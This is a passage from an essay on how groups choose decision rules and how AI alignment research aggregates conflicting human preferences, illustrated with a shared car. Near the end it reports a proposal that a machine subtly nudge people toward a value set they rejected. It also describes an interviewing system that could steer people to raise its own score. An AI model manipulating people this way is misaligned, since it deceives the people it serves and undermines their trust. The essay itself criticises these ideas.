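Relaxing the test doesn't help much either. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* groups rules into families and lets a rule pass if it picks any member of its own family. The only families that pass are the family of all neutral rules and those made up entirely of dictatorships and anti-dictatorships. Many methods that award points by rank, as the Borda count does, pass a still weaker test, but methods that pick Condorcet winners fail it.

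All these results concern rules that depend only on rankings. Greater stake also depends on how much people would gain, and it always selects itself if people want rules only for the outcomes they produce. When Ana and Ben use it to choose a rule, Ana has 10 at stake and Ben has 6, so it selects her favourite, greater stake. This is unlikely to persuade Ben, because it counts the same 10 and 6 again, on a scale he may not accept. Turns may or may not select itself. If Ben chose the last rule, Ana chooses next, and she will choose greater stake.

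#### When successive levels converge

A group can escape the regress without a self-selecting rule if every rule it might use at some level leads to the same outcome. Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita illustrate this with a group of 14 people. Ten rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and four rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The group agrees to consider plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, in which each person votes against one option and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. Plurality and the Borda count pick *a*, but anti-plurality picks *b* because nobody ranks it last.

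The group then votes on the rules. The ten who prefer *a* don't mind whether they get it through plurality or the Borda count. So suppose four of them put plurality first, six put the Borda count first, and all ten put anti-plurality last. The other four rank anti-plurality first, plurality second and the Borda count third.

| Rule | What it picks among the options | What it picks among the rules | Final outcome if the group uses it to choose a rule |
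|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *a* | Borda count | *a* |
| Borda count | *a* | Plurality | *a* |
| Anti-plurality | *b* | Plurality | *a* |

No rule picks itself, but the outcome is now *a* whichever rule the group uses to choose the rule, so the group has no reason to ask which one it should use.

In a very large group whose members rank three options at random, at least two of these three rules disagree about 46.5 percent of the time. Suzuki and Horita calculate that the levels can still converge in 98.2 percent of cases. In nearly all the rest, the three rules pick three different options, and the group is stuck like the 19 voters above. Suzuki and Horita assume that the group has already agreed on a short list of rules, and they count a case as convergent if it converges under at least one way of breaking ties between rules.

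Riker's point holds for this kind of convergence, since the four people who wanted *b* lost to the same ten opponents, one level higher. The convergence does show that the same conflict need not go on forever. But when Ana and Ben have only derived preferences, neither has a majority, and they disagree as much on the tenth level as on the first.

### When people care about the rules themselves

Koray and Slinko acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for people who object to a dictatorship even when it would benefit them. If people's preferences about rules are independent of their preferences about outcomes, they needn't repeat the same conflict at the next level. Ana might want the car and still think people should take turns with it. They can still disagree about the rules, though.

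Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) point out in *Social Mechanism Design* that Buchanan and Tullock called the selection of a rule "itself a group choice" and warned that rules for adopting rules lead to an infinite regress. Buchanan and Tullock stopped the regress by requiring unanimity for the choice of a constitution. Abramowitz and Mattei answer that people may not unanimously support unanimity, and might even unanimously oppose it. They might oppose it because they distrust unanimous verdicts. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, acquits a defendant if every judge votes to convict, and a group with that distrust could unanimously adopt such a rule.

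Abramowitz and Mattei also think the fear of regress is unfounded. In their view, people's preferences over rules, and over rules for choosing rules, are limited in complexity and follow from a few principles. It would be strange for someone to insist that a voting rule must pick Condorcet winners, that the group must choose this rule by awarding points, and that it must choose the points method by plurality. A person who believes in majority voting will probably want it at every level.

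This seems plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment to support it. People can also run out of preferences without reaching agreement. Ana may have no view on how to choose between rules and still disagree with Ben about which rule is right.

#### Finding a decision that people will accept

Instead of asking which rule is right, Abramowitz and Mattei ask which decision the most people would accept, where a decision includes both the outcome and the rule behind it. They distinguish several kinds of people:

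- **Pure consequentialists** accept a decision if they accept the outcome.
- **Pure proceduralists** accept it if they accept the rule.
- **Pure disjunctivists** accept it if they accept either one.
- **Implementation-indifferent people** don't mind which rule the group actually used, as long as one they accept would have given the same outcome.

Their basic algorithm for pure disjunctivists counts the people who accept each possible outcome. For each outcome, it then finds the rule leading there that would win over the most of the remaining people. It picks the outcome and rule with the highest combined count.

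Suppose Ana and Ben want to go to the beach and Dina wants the hills. Ana would accept the hills if they took turns, because it is Dina's turn to choose. Dina would accept the beach if they took a majority vote. Ben just wants the beach.

| Outcome | Who accepts the outcome | Best rule leading to it | Who accepts because of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Ana, Ben | Majority | Dina | 3 |
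| Hills | Dina | Turns | Ana | 2 |

The algorithm picks the beach by majority vote. All three people accept the beach, although they never agreed on a rule. A simpler algorithm works for implementation-indifferent people. For each person, it lists the outcomes they accept, either directly or because a rule they accept would produce them, and then it picks the outcome on the most lists. Abramowitz and Mattei add a version for yes-or-no votes that saves work by leaving out anyone who would accept both results or neither.

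These algorithms look for the best available decision and can't guarantee a good one. For example, 100 people might vote on a proposal under a rule that requires anywhere from 51 to 100 votes. If people care only about getting the outcome they voted for, majority rule satisfies at least half of them. If each person cares only about the rule and accepts just one threshold, we can only be sure that some threshold has at least two supporters, because there are 50 thresholds for 100 people. Caring about procedure can therefore make agreement harder. It helps most when people treat the procedure as a second reason to accept a decision, as Dina does. If everyone who loses a vote accepts majority rule, everyone accepts the decision, even if the winners care only about winning.

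#### Amending a rule step by step

Abramowitz and Mattei get a stronger result for groups deciding how many votes a change should need. They assume each person has a favourite threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it in either direction. They also assume that people accept a decision about the threshold if they wanted that result or if their favourite threshold would have produced it.

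Their method begins with the current threshold and proposes raising it by one vote. The group decides under the threshold it already has, and stops when a proposal fails. Suppose ten people have these favourites:

| Votes needed for a change | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who like this best | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The group starts with a threshold of six votes, a simple majority. Eight people support raising it to seven, more than the six needed. Seven support raising it to eight, exactly the number needed. Only four of the required eight support raising it to nine, so the threshold stays at eight.

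Everyone accepts each of these decisions. When the last proposal fails, the people whose favourite is nine or ten are disappointed, but the proposal would have failed under their stricter thresholds too. The others didn't want the increase. When a proposal passes, anyone who opposed it prefers a lower threshold, under which it would also have passed.

This depends on where the group starts. If it already requires nine votes, the proposal to raise the threshold to ten fails, and the method leaves it at nine. Six people would rather lower it to eight, but that would take nine votes. If they tried and failed, the two people whose favourite threshold is six could fairly complain that the proposal would have passed under their own rule. A group that starts at ten would stay there even though eight of its ten members want a lower threshold. Abramowitz and Mattei therefore see advantages in starting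 from a simple majority, but a group that has started elsewhere can't easily switch to one.

#### Counting verdicts instead of rules

In *How to Reach Legitimate Decisions When the Procedure Is Controversial* (2005), Franz Dietrich proposes a way for a group to decide without first choosing a procedure. Each person names the procedure they think is right, the group applies each of those procedures, and it chooses the outcome reached by the procedures of the most people. He bases this on procedural autonomy, the principle that a group's own judgments about procedure should determine how it decides.

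Suppose Ana, Ben and Dina each name a rule for deciding whether Ana or Ben gets the car. Ana says they should take turns, Ben says whoever booked first should get it, and Dina says whoever has more at stake should. A vote on the rules would be a three-way tie. But Ben gets the car under both Ana's rule and his own, so he wins by two verdicts to one. Dietrich's method uses the fact that people with different norms often agree on verdicts.

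Dina might object that counting verdicts is itself a procedure, and that nobody asked whether she accepts it. Dietrich can point to procedural autonomy, but Dina could reject that too. The method also does little to filter out self-interest. If people name whichever rule gives them what they want, counting verdicts is the same as counting votes for outcomes. If only Ana and Ben are involved, and Ana names greater stake while Ben names turns, the result is a tie.

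#### Keeping the levels consistent

Suzuki and Horita have also studied how a group might rank its options, its rules, its rules for choosing rules, and so on, all at once. They consider two requirements that sound reasonable:

- The group should rank one rule above another exactly when it ranks the first rule's result above the second's.
- If everyone prefers the rules that lead to one thing over the rules that lead to another, at every higher level, the group should rank the first thing higher.

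They prove that no method can always meet both requirements, even if people mostly care about results. The problem arises when two rules lead to the same result. Suppose Ana and Ben would both rather follow a calendar than have a landlord assign the car, although both rules would give it to Ben this Saturday. If their preferences at higher levels also favour the calendar, they must rank it above the landlord to meet the second requirement, but rank the two equally to meet the first.

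The conflict disappears if people care only about results, but that would bring back the disputes between plurality and the Borda count. It seems better to drop the first requirement. Ana and Ben aren't mistaken to prefer the calendar, and they lose nothing by ranking two rules differently when both produce the same result.

### How the levels can end

In practice the levels always end, because Saturday comes and somebody drives the car or nobody does. What matters is whether they end somewhere that Ana and Ben can both accept. There are four main possibilities:

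| Way to stop | What it assumes | What it offers Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | All the rules still under discussion lead to one outcome | Settles the matter if they are choosing between turns and booking order, but not between turns and greater stake |
| Unanimity at some level | Everyone accepts the same way of choosing a rule | They might toss a coin between their two rules |
| A self-selecting rule | Picking itself is a reason to use a rule | Greater stake qualifies, but so does "Ben decides" |
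| A default | Some rule applies until they agree on another | An outcome this Saturday, whether or not they agree |

Convergence requires the least of people, since they never have to agree on a rule. But it may settle only the present case, because taking turns and following booking order could lead to different outcomes next week.

Unanimity at a higher level is probably the best outcome if Ana and Ben can reach it. Even if they firmly disagree about whether to go by turns or by greater stake, they may both think a coin toss is a fair way to choose between those rules, and the loser would then have accepted the method. Going up a level can help because they may have fewer fixed opinions about how to choose rules than about the rules themselves. If they care only about this Saturday, however, tossing a coin between the rules gives them the same odds as tossing it for the car.

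Self-selection is a weak reason to adopt a rule. It does avoid one problem, since a rule that selects a rival over itself gives its own supporters a reason to abandon it. But a dictatorship passes this test better than most fair rules do, and four rival rules can pass it at once. The fact that a rule selects itself also gives no reason to adopt it to someone who doesn't already accept the rule.

#### Who gains from a default

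A default applies when the other methods fail, and it also affects whether people try them. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a coin toss between greater stake and turns, which would be worth 5 to Ana and 3 to Ben on average this Saturday. Whether they agree to it depends on what happens if they don't:

| If they fail to agree | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Who gains by agreeing to the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
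| Whoever had the car last keeps it | 10 | 0 | Only Ben |
| Whoever booked first gets it | 0 | 6 | Only Ana |
| The car stays in the garage | 0 | 0 | Both |

A person who benefits from the default can insist on unanimity and refuse to agree to any change. Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity requirement gives this power to anyone who benefits from a group's existing rules. An old rule's survival is then little evidence of its merits, as with Barbera and Jackson's self-stable constitutions.

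A default that neither person wants gives both a reason to agree. Ana loses 10 and Ben loses 6 if the car stays in the garage, so he can hold out a little more easily, but neither can get the car by stalling. The drawback is that they may still fail to agree and both miss their trips.

Choosing the default could also start another regress, but a default usually already exists because of habit, the law or who holds the keys. Ana and Ben can improve on that by picking a default before they have a dispute, when neither knows whom it will favour.

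### Whether several fixed points are a problem

Ana and Ben may each have thought carefully and still disagree. Suppose Ana thinks the car should go where it does the most good. If asked why doing good should matter more than equal treatment, she says people will be better off if it does. Ben thinks equal treatment should come first, because any other standard would allow one person's gains to override the other's claim. Each has a consistent set of views about cars, rules and how to choose rules. Both sets are fixed points, so neither Ana nor Ben will change their mind by reflecting further on their own terms.

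One reader of *The self-unalignment problem* replied that we should expect this, because there are many reasonable ways to describe what a person wants, and these can lead to several stable results, or fixed points. The reader thinks any method that is supposed to find a single fixed point must put "its thumb on the scales" somewhere. But the reader also thinks many of the fixed points are good, so people need only a way of reasoning that they trust by their own standards to end up somewhere acceptable.

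A co-author of the post replied that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people setting up a process they don't understand and ending up somewhere bad. He would expect a reasonable result from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of increasingly powerful language models that each helped decide how to train the next.

The reader seems right that having several fixed points is a fact about people, not a failure of their reasoning. Having several may not matter much for one person. If Ana could settle on either taking turns or deferring to whoever has the greater stake after careful thought, and would be content with either, she can follow whichever she reaches first.

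Two people in a dispute are in a different position, because one fixed point gives the car to Ana and the other gives it to Ben. A mediator could truthfully tell them that both fixed points are good, but they would still need to know who gets the car. A mediator who claimed that careful reflection could lead only to taking turns would be siding with Ben while appearing neutral.

Several fixed points do less harm if each person regards the other's as reasonable. Ana can think greater stake is the better rule and still accept that a fair-minded person could choose turns. If Ben is equally accepting of greater stake, they can toss a coin between the two rules, and the loser still gets a rule they can respect. But if Ben believes Ana only talks about doing good because she usually has the greater stake, he will probably refuse the toss. She would then have to convince him that she means it, perhaps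 by handing over the keys on a Saturday when he needs the car more.

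## Using these preferences in AI systems

Ana and Ben could let an AI system manage the car's calendar. The system would need a rule for the Saturdays they both want. Any system that serves people with conflicting preferences needs such a rule. A chatbot, for instance, gives advice about abortion both to people who consider it murder and to people who consider it a right. Some AI alignment researchers therefore became interested in how people want such conflicts settled, hoping that developers wouldn't have to pick a side.

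The usual alternative is to add up what everyone wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the theoretical case for this to a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that everyone's preferences meet the standard axioms for choice under risk, that people agree about the probabilities, and that the system meets the axioms too. If the system also ranks one option above another whenever everybody does, its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

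*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, which would give Ana the car by 10 to 6, but the theorem allows other weights. Ben gets the car if his weight is more than 1.67 times hers. Unless people's utilities already include a liking for the toss itself, a system that maximises the weighted sum never rates a coin toss above both alternatives, because a toss is worth exactly halfway between giving the car to Ana and giving it to Ben. The economist Peter Diamond raised this sort of objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

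Developers have also added up people's preferences without deliberately choosing a rule for combining them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2024 result that pooling different people's comparisons this way amounts to a Borda count.

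Suppose five people compare three possible answers, and each pair comes up equally often. Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent and C wins 20 percent. Training therefore favours B, the winner under a Borda count, although three of the five people prefer A to B. Without C, training would have favoured A. Nobody asked the five people whether they wanted their disagreement settled by a Borda count or whether C should be included.

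### Building one person's utility function

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a plan that gave people's views about their own preferences a formal role. He wanted to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function that an AI system could follow. The plan has four main steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight for how strongly the person feels.
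2. Group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up.
3. Adjust the weights using the person's meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
4. Adjust the method itself using the person's preferences about the synthesis, such as a view that simple preferences should count for more.

Armstrong looked for partial preferences in how people picture a situation, because behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants. A person who loses at chess might have tried to win and played badly, or might have lost on purpose.

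Suppose Ana's want for the car has a weight of 6 and her wish to be considerate to Ben has a weight of 4, so the sum favours taking the car. If she also has a strong wish to be less selfish, step 3 might halve the first weight to 3, and the sum would favour leaving the car to Ben. A faint wish to be less selfish might only reduce it to 5, and she would still take the car. Armstrong, like Franklin and colleagues, didn't think that a weak meta-preference should overrule a strong want just because it is at a higher level.

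He made an exception to simple addition for preferences about what sort of person one is. He suggested taking something close to the lowest score for these, so that meeting one ideal very well couldn't make up for badly failing another.

Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. Armstrong avoided such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one refer only to those at lower levels. His standard method combines the meta-preferences at the highest level, even if they conflict with that method. The result determines how to combine the next level down, and so on.

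This stops the regress by applying Armstrong's method at the top by default, whether or not the person would have chosen it. It also leaves out preferences that can't fit the ordering. For example, people often reject values simply because someone else has told them what their values are. If the system tells Ana what she really wants, she may say no for that reason alone, and Armstrong had no firm answer to this.

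He gave his approach at least a 10 percent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would help with other methods. Developers instead trained the large language models of the following years mainly on people's comparisons of answers and on written lists of principles.

#### Combining several people

Armstrong's plan produces one person's utility function, so it can't settle who gets the car. In a companion post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, he began with the obvious method of weighting each person's function by intensity and adding them up. Like Dworkin, he worried that including preferences about how other people live could give a majority too much power over everyone else.

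Armstrong considered two ways to filter people's preferences. The first removes every preference about other people, including Ana's preference for taking turns and any wish that strangers should have basic rights. The second removes only preferences for other people to suffer. It would keep Ana's preference, but Armstrong admitted that the line is hard to draw. For example, wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have lower status. He guessed that most people would accept the second filter, because they usually care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

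Even with no such preferences to filter out, the result depends on how losses are scaled. Simple addition gives the car to Ana, who would lose 10 by going without it, while Ben would lose 6. One reader of the post proposed dividing each person's loss by what they would lose, on average, if someone picked at random made the decision. That average is 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben, so going without the car counts as 10/5 = 2 for Ana and 6/3 = 2 for Ben, and neither has the better claim.

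### Fixing values too early

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that Armstrong's plan could lock in people's values before they had thought them through. Dai himself, for example, valued positive conscious experience but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have it, and he didn't see how machine learning could extend his preference to cases he couldn't judge himself. People try to answer such questions by doing philosophy, so he thought an AI system would have to learn to do philosophy too.

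Dai also worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences. If moral questions have correct answers, a plan that builds each person's values out of that person's own standards could commit most of the future to mistakes. He had a small hope that people would find a clearly right way to do philosophy in time, as they largely have for mathematics. Otherwise, he thought, countries would need to coordinate so that competition didn't push anyone into fixing values early.

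Armstrong replied that he was looking for an adequate result because he doubted that an ideal one exists. He said that if someone had compelling reasons for a moral view, people could hear those reasons and their preferences would change. He expected human values to stabilize in any case, and preferred starting from a decent synthesis to letting them drift until they did. He would give less weight to meta-preferences that people held confidently but out of ignorance.

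That last concession brings back an outside judge. Suppose Ana says turns should never have exceptions, but has never considered a funeral. A system that gives her rule less weight has decided that she hasn't thought about it enough. She might well agree, but asking her about funerals would be simpler. Armstrong's point about drift doesn't show that anyone has to fix values soon. A calendar system could follow Ana's rule this year and ask her again next year, although such a review is easier to arrange for a car than for a technology that rival companies and governments are racing to build.

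### Asking which values are wiser

Later projects asked people about values directly. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complained in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that many of these were too vague to guide a system. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People who agree on the second may be like Ana and Ben when both want whatever is fair.

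Klingefjord and colleagues used a narrower definition of a value, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for more than its usefulness. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second is a value in this sense.

A chatbot interviewed participants about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It wrote up each person's answer as a "values card". One person might want the system to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. Each judgment adds an arrow from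 one card to the wiser one, and together the arrows form a "moral graph".

Someone then has to use the arrows to pick a winner. Suppose eight people compare card A with card B, and all think B is wiser. Only three compare B with card C, and all three think C is wiser. Counting votes makes B the winner by eight to three. A method such as PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, makes C the winner because it passes B's score on to the cards B points to. This lets a value rise to the top even if few people have voted on it directly. Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts.

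A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Many also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them than before.

This is encouraging, since the proposal about global preferences depends on people calling a procedure fair even when they lose under it. But the losers in this study gave up very little. They weren't facing an abortion decision themselves, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so nobody had to use a model trained on the results. The values were also easier to combine than the political positions behind them. A chatbot can, in one reply, encourage the girl to make her own choice and suggest that she talk to an older relative.

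Nobody can combine Ana's Saturday with Ben's in that way. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't best suited to conflicts where one side's gain is basically the other's loss. Deciding which value is wiser is also different from deciding how to settle a conflict. Ana may think that visiting the sick is a wiser use of a car than going to the beach, and still think it is Ben's turn to use it.

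### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree to, rather than add up people's preferences. They compared this to a self-driving car following the rules of the road. Preferences would still matter, but as evidence of what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most may say yes. Adding up their answers might fairly measure how much they would enjoy it, but not whether they think it would be right, because they weren't asked that. A rule that gives copyright holders a veto could be better, and the users themselves might prefer it after thinking about the downsides. For judgments about harmful language, the researchers suggest giving more weight to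 the people it harms, or even following whoever objects most strongly.

They also argue that norms are more practical. No developer with a realistic chance of building very powerful AI has much incentive to serve everyone's combined preferences impartially, but self-interested developers can all benefit from rules that prevent conflict. A system can learn a limited set of rules more easily than everyone's preferences about everything. The public can also debate a rule without understanding how the system works.

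There are three replies to the worry that people won't agree. The first is that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This avoids a lot of negotiation but faces Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is not a contract.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second reply is that people who disagree can often use separate systems. Ana's assistant can be blunt and Ben's polite without either person losing anything. This avoids many conflicts that a single shared system would create, and is probably their best point. They accept that it works only when one person's system has little effect on anyone else.

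For the conflicts that remain, *Local versus Global Preferences* predicts that people will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's gains, but it doesn't test this directly. The 2022 survey on ways of settling moral disputes gives the prediction some support, though its respondents approved of several methods at once. People who choose a norm of favoring whoever has the greater stake would still have to argue about the scale.

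In 2025 several researchers from both projects, including Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe and Zhi-Xuan, extended these ideas in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argued that aligning AI systems isn't enough if the companies, markets and governments that use them reward something else.

### What single comparisons leave out

To learn which rule someone favours, researchers usually ask about one case at a time, with two options and no way to decline. Flanigan and Si show that this can go badly wrong. In their model, a person judges a whole rule by several weighted priorities. Some of these can be applied to a single case, but others, such as equal sharing, depend on what the rule does in the other cases.

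Suppose a developer wants to know how Ben's friend Carl thinks the calendar should assign two Saturdays. Carl puts a weight of 0.9 on equal sharing and 0.1 on favouring Ben.

| Plan | Score for equal sharing | Score for favouring Ben | Value to Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Saturday each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both to Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer asks Carl who should have the first Saturday. If Ana has the second, equal sharing favours Ben, and if Ben has the second, it favours Ana. Carl doesn't know who has the second, and if he gives both possibilities the same weight, they cancel out. Only his slight bias towards Ben is left, so he answers "Ben". He gives the same answer about the second Saturday for the same reason. The system learns to give Ben both Saturdays, a plan that Carl values at 0.1, although he values another available plan at 0.95.

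Flanigan and Si prove that asking more questions of this kind can't solve the problem when the considerations cancel exactly, because Carl would give the same answers whether he cared about equality a great deal or not at all. The answers can also mislead when the considerations almost cancel. Someone who thinks Ana should have slightly more than half the Saturdays may answer every question with "Ana", and seem to want her to have them all.

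Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to work out how much each one matters. They think a group could use the same method to find out which of its members' priorities really clash, and where some members don't mind. They propose this as a direction for research and haven't tried it on people.

#### When people have to choose

Forcing people to choose causes further errors. Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to pick which of two candidates should get a benefit, even when they were torn or indifferent. The table shows the share of available value that the resulting rules lost, depending on how people chose in those cases.

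| How people choose when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small enough that a developer might not notice them, but the person harmed by the worst decision would. In one setting, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 percent when the simulated people could say they were undecided, compared with 1.2 percent when they had to choose.

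These people reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si point out that real people might use the option to avoid thinking. Still, real people do get stuck. Flanigan and Si looked at interviews in which 20 people decided who should receive a kidney, and 18 showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

#### Letting people vote on the rule

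Developers can also put the rule itself to a vote. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, had people play an investment game under different rules for sharing the proceeds, then vote on which to use for another round. They had trained an AI system to design a rule that would win such votes, and its rule beat several familiar ones, including equal shares for everyone.

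This comes closer to asking for a global preference than comparing answers does, because the players chose a rule that then applied to them. But they had just seen what each rule paid them and knew how much money they had started with. They may therefore have voted for the rule that paid them more, and a rule designed to win votes may simply pay a majority well.

### Questions that steer the answer

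An interview can influence people without their noticing, whereas voting at least makes the choice visible. Suppose one interviewer first asks Ana where the car would do the most good. She talks about her sick uncle, decides that need should come first, and then reasons that people should choose rules by how much good they do. Another interviewer first asks whether Ben's claim to a Saturday should depend on how exciting her plans are. She says no, decides on taking turns, and then reasons that people should choose rules that treat everyone equally. Both sets of views are consistent, and Ana could sincerely endorse either. If there are as many fixed points as Kulveit and Hadshar suspect, the interviewer's first question may determine which one she reaches.

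Armstrong warned in 2019 that a question can create a preference that wasn't there before, and that longer conversations can create more extreme ones. The risk is greater if the system asking the questions also scores itself by the answers, since it can then raise its score by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. He proposed using only short hypothetical questions that don't put people in an unusual state of mind, and ignoring views that someone could be argued into only by a long chain of persuasion.

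Short questions exclude some good arguments along with the bad ones. Dai wanted people to think for longer before anyone locked in their values, while Armstrong wanted to record their preferences before anyone could talk them into new ones, and it is hard to do both in one interview.

More troublingly, Armstrong also suggested that if people reject a safe set of values merely because a machine presented it, we might want the machine to nudge them subtly towards accepting it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't just let people change their minds, and pointed out that they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader seems right. Ana's endorsement of taking turns matters because she can be held to it, and she could fairly disown a rule that Ben had manipulated her into accepting.

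The chatbot interviews behind the moral graph raise the same question in a milder form. Participants who left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them may have discovered their values or acquired them during the conversation. A developer could check by varying the opening questions or the interviewer's style across similar people. If the answers hardly change, steering probably isn't a serious problem. If they change a lot, recording that Ana has no settled view would be more honest than using her first answer.

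### The designer's own rule

Someone also has to write the questions, choose whom to ask and decide how to combine the answers. Each of these choices can determine the outcome, so the designer's method is itself a settlement rule, and usually one that nobody else agreed to. In the example with three answers, including C made B win. In the moral graph example, whether B or C wins depends on how someone reads the arrows.

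Armstrong described some of his choices as deliberate and somewhat arbitrary. He compared them to starting the design of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, then letting an AI system work out the details. He also warned designers to notice when they were overriding a person's own views about how to synthesise preferences. He thought this might be unavoidable, because most people have never considered the question.

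His defence was that people's meta-preferences could change the starting design if they felt strongly enough. That makes the default less of an imposition, but the designer still decides how strongly they must feel. If Ana needs a weight of 50 to replace addition, and hardly anyone feels that strongly about it, addition will remain the default.

Every method needs a starting rule, so designers can't reasonably be expected to find a neutral one. They could run several plausible rules and look for cases where the results differ. If all the rules give the same answer, the choice between them doesn't matter in that case. In the three-answer example, A wins a majority vote against B, but B wins the Borda count, so the people affected should have a say. The developer still chooses which rules to run, but would find it harder to pass off a disputed choice as a technical detail.

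### Leaving some disagreements open

All these methods try to produce an answer that people can share, but some critics think this is the wrong aim. In 2025 Joel Leibo and colleagues compared society to a patchwork quilt, and rejected the assumption that reasonable people would come to agree given enough information and time. They recommended letting communities set their own norms for AI systems, with several overlapping authorities to manage conflicts between communities.

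Agonists in political theory go further, arguing that conflict is a permanent and often healthy part of life together, and that institutions should keep it civil without trying to end it. Chantal Mouffe, the best-known defender of agonism, wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries with a right to keep fighting for their side, not as enemies. An agonist argument appeared in a 2025 debate about a "conservative vision" for AI alignment. On this view, a system that worked out everyone's deeper preferences and quietly removed their disputes would take away something valuable, even if it got the preferences right.

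This is partly true even in a shared household. If the calendar system assigned every Saturday without any discussion, Ana and Ben would argue less, but they would also know less about each other. Ana might never learn that Ben's beach trips are the only time he sees his brother.

But managing a disagreement also takes rules. A parliament that never settles whether abortion is wrong still has to vote on whether to allow it, and its members need to accept the vote. So the agonist too needs people to share a global preference, for procedures that let the losing side try again. This is a smaller demand than agreement on the best rule, and it partly answers Dai's worry about lock-in, because no decision is final. Ana and Ben could let the system use turn-taking until the summer and then argue about the rule again.

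Reconsidering the rule in the summer can't undo Ana's missing a funeral in the spring. Leaving each community to its own norms also has limits, because communities interact. Ana's assistant can follow her norms and Ben's can follow his until both try to book the same car.
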